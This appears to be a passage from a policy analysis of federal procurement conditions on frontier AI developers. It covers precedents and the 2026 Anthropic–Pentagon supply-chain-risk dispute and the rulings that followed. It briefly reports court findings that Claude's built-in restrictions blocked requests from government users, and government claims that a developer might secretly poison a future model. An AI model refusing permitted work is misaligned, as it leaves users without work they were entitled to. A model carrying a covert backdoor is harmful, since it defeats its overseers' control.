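The actual cost could be higher because customers who move to a rival may not come back, and Northgate would still have to pay for computers it had already reserved. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). It went back to an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic could survive a delay, since it held about $131 billion in cash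 and short-term investments at the end of June (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but that is a poor reason to accept one for a $100 million contract.

A delay would cost a developer much less if every leading developer had to accept it, because customers would have fewer alternatives. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone, even though its chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down. A procurement condition doesn't solve this problem, because even if all of Northgate's rivals sign and comply, Northgate can leave, release its model three months before theirs and win some of their customers.

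The agency could narrow the condition so that it delays only the government version. Northgate would then lose at most one quarter of its federal sales, worth $12.5 million in margin, and would keep its contracts. But the public would get the underlying model on the original date.

The government could also try to pay for the delay, but covering the cost through sales alone would require it to spend $1.35 billion a year with Northgate, 13.5 times the Pentagon ceiling. SpaceX already has more federal business than that, with $3.7 billion in annual sales. Even at a 20% margin, those sales would bring in about $750 million a year in profit, so SpaceX might accept a costly condition on Grok if refusing put its rocket contracts at risk.

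### Google and Project Maven

The closest precedent for an AI company giving up federal work is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google joined as a subcontractor in 2017. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive to cancel the work, and some resigned. In June, Google told staff it would not seek to renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

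Press reports valued the contract at around $9 million, less than 0.01% of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2018. Internal emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, still less than 0.2% of that revenue. Angry engineers were a much greater threat to Google than the lost revenue, so A was negative and leaving was an easy choice.

Google's absence from defence AI was temporary. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. It won a share of the later cloud contract in 2022, dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and received its Pentagon AI award that July.

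Like Google, today's developers have large commercial businesses and small defence contracts, and they depend on scarce researchers who may object to military work. But Google left because of how the government would use its technology, while a safety condition concerns how the developer behaves. Staff who opposed Maven might well support a duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Google also left without serious punishment from the government, so it had no reason to give H much weight. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer that left would have to consider H.

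The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Palantir later became central to Maven. An agency that can easily replace a developer has less reason to soften a condition to keep that developer. But if the developer leaves, the condition no longer covers it.

### Colleges that gave up federal aid

Two small private colleges left federal student-aid programmes to escape conditions that applied to the whole college. Hillsdale College in Michigan, which had refused to certify that it complied with Title IX, stopped accepting federal student aid after the 1984 *Grove City* ruling. Grove City College left the federal grant programme at about the same time and stopped taking part in federal student loans in 1996. Both replaced the aid with private money and are still open.

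Only about 140 of Grove City's 2,200 students had federal grants when the case began, so the college could afford to leave the grant programme. The comparison with AI developers is fairly close here, because the aid was a small part of the college's finances and officials wanted the condition to govern much more than the aid. Leaving also freed both colleges from Title IX.

Hillsdale and Grove City objected to federal control on principle and were willing to give up federal money to stay independent, even though they denied that they discriminated. A company with shareholders is more likely to decide by comparing costs. The colleges could also appeal to donors who admired their decision, while a developer that dropped its contracts would have to rely on customers and investors.

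The great majority of American colleges still accept federal aid and its conditions because so many of their students depend on it. A wide condition can therefore survive for decades if the money is important enough to most recipients, but the Pentagon's 2025 awards aren't that important to OpenAI.

### Companies that left the defence market

Many smaller companies have left defence contracting or avoided it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the number of small businesses receiving Defense Department contracts fell by 43% between fiscal 2011 and 2020, while the amount the department committed to small businesses rose by about 15%.

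The figures don't prove that compliance costs are to blame, because the department also combined many small purchases into larger contracts, and some companies may have closed, merged or lost bids. A 2017 GAO review is better evidence about motives because auditors asked companies why they avoided defence work. One company estimated that preparing a Pentagon proposal took 25 full-time employees 12 months and cost millions of dollars, while a similar commercial proposal took three part-time employees two months and cost thousands.

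In 1994 the consultants Coopers & Lybrand and TASC estimated that Pentagon rules added about 18% to contractors' costs, excluding the materials they bought from others. An extra cost of that size could make a small supplier stop selling to the Pentagon, particularly if it had commercial customers.

Frontier developers also have plenty of commercial customers, so they too can give up federal contracts. But they can easily afford the paperwork that discourages a small manufacturer. The 18% premium applied to defence work, so a company with little defence work paid little. A company-wide release delay, by contrast, costs the most for developers with the largest commercial sales, who are often the ones whose models the government most wants to influence.

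### Obligations that survive a departure

A developer can't always drop a contract as soon as it dislikes a condition. Under an ordinary FAR contract, only the government can terminate for convenience. If the contractor stops work, the government can terminate for default and charge it the extra cost of a replacement. A GSA schedule contract is easier to leave, since either side can cancel with 30 days' notice, though the seller must still complete orders it has already accepted. For the Pentagon's other transaction agreements, the exit terms are whatever the parties negotiated.

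Some duties continue after a contract ends. Former contractors must still protect classified information, and the government can often inspect their records for three years after the final payment. Former contractors under the GSA clause must also delete government data. A developer that lied about its safety tests could face a False Claims Act suit, normally up to six years after the violation and sometimes up to ten.

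These duties mainly concern past work and government information. A promise to test future models would normally end with the contract unless it was written to last longer. Suppose Northgate began training a dangerous model in March, dropped its contract in June, and released the model in September. A clause that required pre-release testing only for models released during the contract would not apply. The agency could close this gap by extending the clause to every model whose training began before the contract ended, whatever its release date.

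A survival clause would be hard to enforce because the agency would have no future payments to withhold. It could sue, but it might struggle to prove how much money it had lost because a former supplier released an untested model to the public. Instead, the agency could hold back part of the price, say $20 million, until Northgate had tested the model. Losing that money by leaving early would be enough to discourage Northgate from skipping a cheap test, but three days of the delay in the example would cost it more. A stronger survival clause would also make Northgate more reluctant to sign.

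## What happened when Anthropic refused a condition

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term. The government went further than ending the contract. It told every agency to stop using Anthropic's models and tried to stop defence contractors from dealing with the company at all. No other frontier developer has publicly refused a federal term and faced penalties like these, so the dispute is the best available evidence of the consequences of refusing.

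### The two exceptions

Much of the detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Since March 2025 the Defense Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model or block a forbidden use. The department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

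In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on the GenAI.mil portal, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memo then made similar language standard for AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

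Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the condition. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

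### The announcement and the formal determinations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Several civilian agencies began cutting off Claude that day.

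The ban on commercial activity threatened far more than Anthropic's federal sales. Anthropic rents computing power from companies that supply the Pentagon, and Hegseth's order would have forced them to choose between Anthropic's payments and their military business. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

The formal determinations came on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received notice on 4 March but did not see one of the determinations until 19 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the main risk analysis, a four-page memo, on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He also kept negotiating, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

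### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks that included its version of the lawful-use term. The published terms barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the department changed its policy.

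Critics objected to the surveillance terms in particular, and in early March Sam Altman announced an amendment. Under the new wording, the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further contract change before they could use the system. Amodei, who as a competitor was not a neutral judge of the contract, had already dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo.

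The amendment suggests that the department cared more about who sets the limits than about surveillance. After OpenAI accepted the general principle, the amendment gave it some of the protection Anthropic had wanted. A developer may therefore get further by signing first and negotiating afterwards, if the department still wants its model.

### How the two statutes reach other contractors

Lawfare recounts that Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified defence networks. The statute lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives a similar power to executive agencies generally, but it defines the risk differently.

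| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | A person |
| What that source may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where the exclusion applies | National security systems, including parts from subcontractors | The agency's prime contracts and subcontracts |
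| Ruling on Anthropic | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both statutes make a refusal more expensive because the developer also loses sales it makes through other companies. For example, an integrator might sell the Pentagon an intelligence tool that runs on Claude. If Anthropic loses only its own contract, the integrator can keep buying Claude for the tool. After a designation, the integrator has to switch to another model, and Anthropic loses a private customer too.

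Neither statute supports a general boycott, so the integrator could still use Claude to write its advertising. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that contractors whose contracts include the FASCSA clauses may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, and stop using them if the department tells them to. Whether this covers a contractor's administrative systems depends on the case. But a cautious company might drop Claude everywhere to avoid having to trace each use.

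The department has not fully used its power under FASCSA. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), in mid-October the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. But it had already told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products. It had also suggested that they could not use those products on certain systems even outside contract work, which may be more than FASCSA allows.

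### The California ruling

Anthropic challenged both designations in court on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the § 3252 designation, Hegseth's order and the President's direction. On 27 August, without a trial, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

On the free-speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Lin found plenty of evidence in the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the same limits for two years and raised a supply-chain risk only after the argument became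 public.

*Umbehr*, the case of the Kansas rubbish haulier, gives agencies acting as buyers some leeway over contractors' speech. Lin held that the government had gone beyond that role by barring Anthropic from all federal work and ordering private companies to boycott it. She added that Anthropic would win even if the government had that leeway.

Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, because the company could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version, but the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

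Finally, Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, not against openly insisting on a contract term. The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required. It did not tell Congress what less drastic measures it had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

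Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. In her view, a developer that refuses a condition can lose the contract, but the government can't blacklist it for criticising the condition.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so three appeals judges heard the other case. In April they refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with courts managing military purchasing during a war. The Iran war had begun within days of the dispute.

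On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. They concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

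Lin had found similar incidents much less alarming. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation involved an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. But the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour, so a few incidents were enough to meet that standard.

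The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision, and that wartime urgency excused the lack of an earlier hearing. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

### Whether the law requires hostile intent

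Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like § 3252, requires malicious intent. The dispute is over the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that because these words follow a list of hostile acts, they should cover only malicious manipulation. The majority held that a supplier's ability to manipulate a product can be a risk whatever its motives. That reading gives agencies very broad power, since almost any software company can change its product in an update.

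The two courts' findings on intent are compatible because the courts were interpreting different statutes. Steptoe notes that the D.C. Circuit accepted that § 3252 requires a bad motive and did not dispute that Anthropic had none. The courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. Lin found that it had, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between the criticism and the government's actions.

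The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for safety conditions, because it lets an agency exclude a supplier, even from other companies' contracts, for refusing a term the agency considers essential to security. A developer that refused to protect its weights would be easy to designate, since an intruder could tamper with the model before the Pentagon received it. Designating a developer that refused to delay an unrelated public release would be much harder, because the release would not affect anything the Pentagon buys.

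### The rehearing request

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, according to MeriTalk. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before anyone did the analysis, and warned that developers can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The group served under presidents of both parties, though its best-known members, such as Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, held their top posts under Democrats.

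*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 10 November that a think tank aligned with President Trump opposed a rehearing. The government filed its own opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept, since the panel's reading of FASCSA could apply to any technology supplier.

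The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is more cautious, saying that such petitions are generally a long shot, but it thinks this one has better odds than most.

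### The government's case for a reliable supplier

The government says it was choosing a supplier it could rely on. Michael repeated this in his CNBC interview of 20 November, which Freedom Bunker quotes. He argued that the military's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a model they can't use for that work is a risk to the chain. He described Anthropic's terms as ruling out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two exceptions in the court record.

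Michael had a better argument in his court declarations. He said Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits at a meeting in December 2025, but only if the department called them for permission in real time. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement. The judges in the D.C. Circuit majority also worried about unpredictability. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". But every large language model has that problem, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals.

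These arguments are better reasons for dropping Anthropic than for designating it. The department could have used its ordinary powers to change suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help. The department's lawyers replied that those powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this concern and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover it. After the talks collapsed, the government still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

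### Claimed losses and actual growth

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The documented losses were smaller but extended beyond defence. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

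Anthropic's annualised revenue rose nearly sixfold between February and October. If "multiple billions" meant $5 billion, the predicted full-year loss was slightly less than the growth in the company's sales from the second quarter to the third.

Anthropic's growth does not prove the prediction wrong. When the government cited the company's rising revenue, Lin gave it little weight because her injunction had already suspended the measures before her. The FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic did grow under that narrower exclusion, at least while the department was still phasing out Claude. Adevărul reports that the company still claims billions in missed business. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because it depends on what the company would have earned without the dispute.

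### Does the threat hold other developers?

Nine months after refusing the condition, Anthropic had kept both of its exceptions, completed a record share sale and signed new terms with the GSA. Most of its customers evidently did not care whether the Pentagon approved of it. Its success suggests that a frontier developer can refuse federal terms and still prosper, in which case such conditions bind only developers willing to accept them.

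The designation may also have frightened other developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted new terms for classified work in the months around the dispute, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. But signing is weak evidence of fear, because the companies may have had no strong objection to the term. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

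Whether a developer would accept a condition depends largely on how much a designation would cost it, since staying avoids that loss. Northgate, the hypothetical developer, earns $50 million from its federal contract and would lose $675 million in profit from a three-month release delay. If leaving also led to a designation that cost it $2 billion a year in sales, it would lose another $1 billion in profit at a 50% margin, so it would accept the delay. If the designation cost it only $150 million in sales, the amount Anthropic expected to lose immediately, Northgate would accept a delay of at most a little over two weeks.

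The lower figure is probably more accurate for a large developer with mostly commercial customers. The most frightening threat, the ban on all commercial activity, had no legal basis, and the surviving designation covers only Pentagon work. A smaller developer that sells mainly through defence contractors has more to lose. It may be unable to pay for months of litigation, so the threat could make it comply even if a court would eventually rule in its favour.

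A threat also works best when accepting the condition removes the danger, because a developer that expects punishment either way has less reason to sign. Hegseth's ultimatum offered Anthropic a way to avoid punishment, but the government later argued that the company might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic.

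The dispute is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a safety duty, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards. Anthropic already gives the government access to its models for voluntary testing, so it might readily accept a contract that required the same tests. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted "any lawful use", which did not require them to delay a release or spend much money, but they might resist a condition that did.
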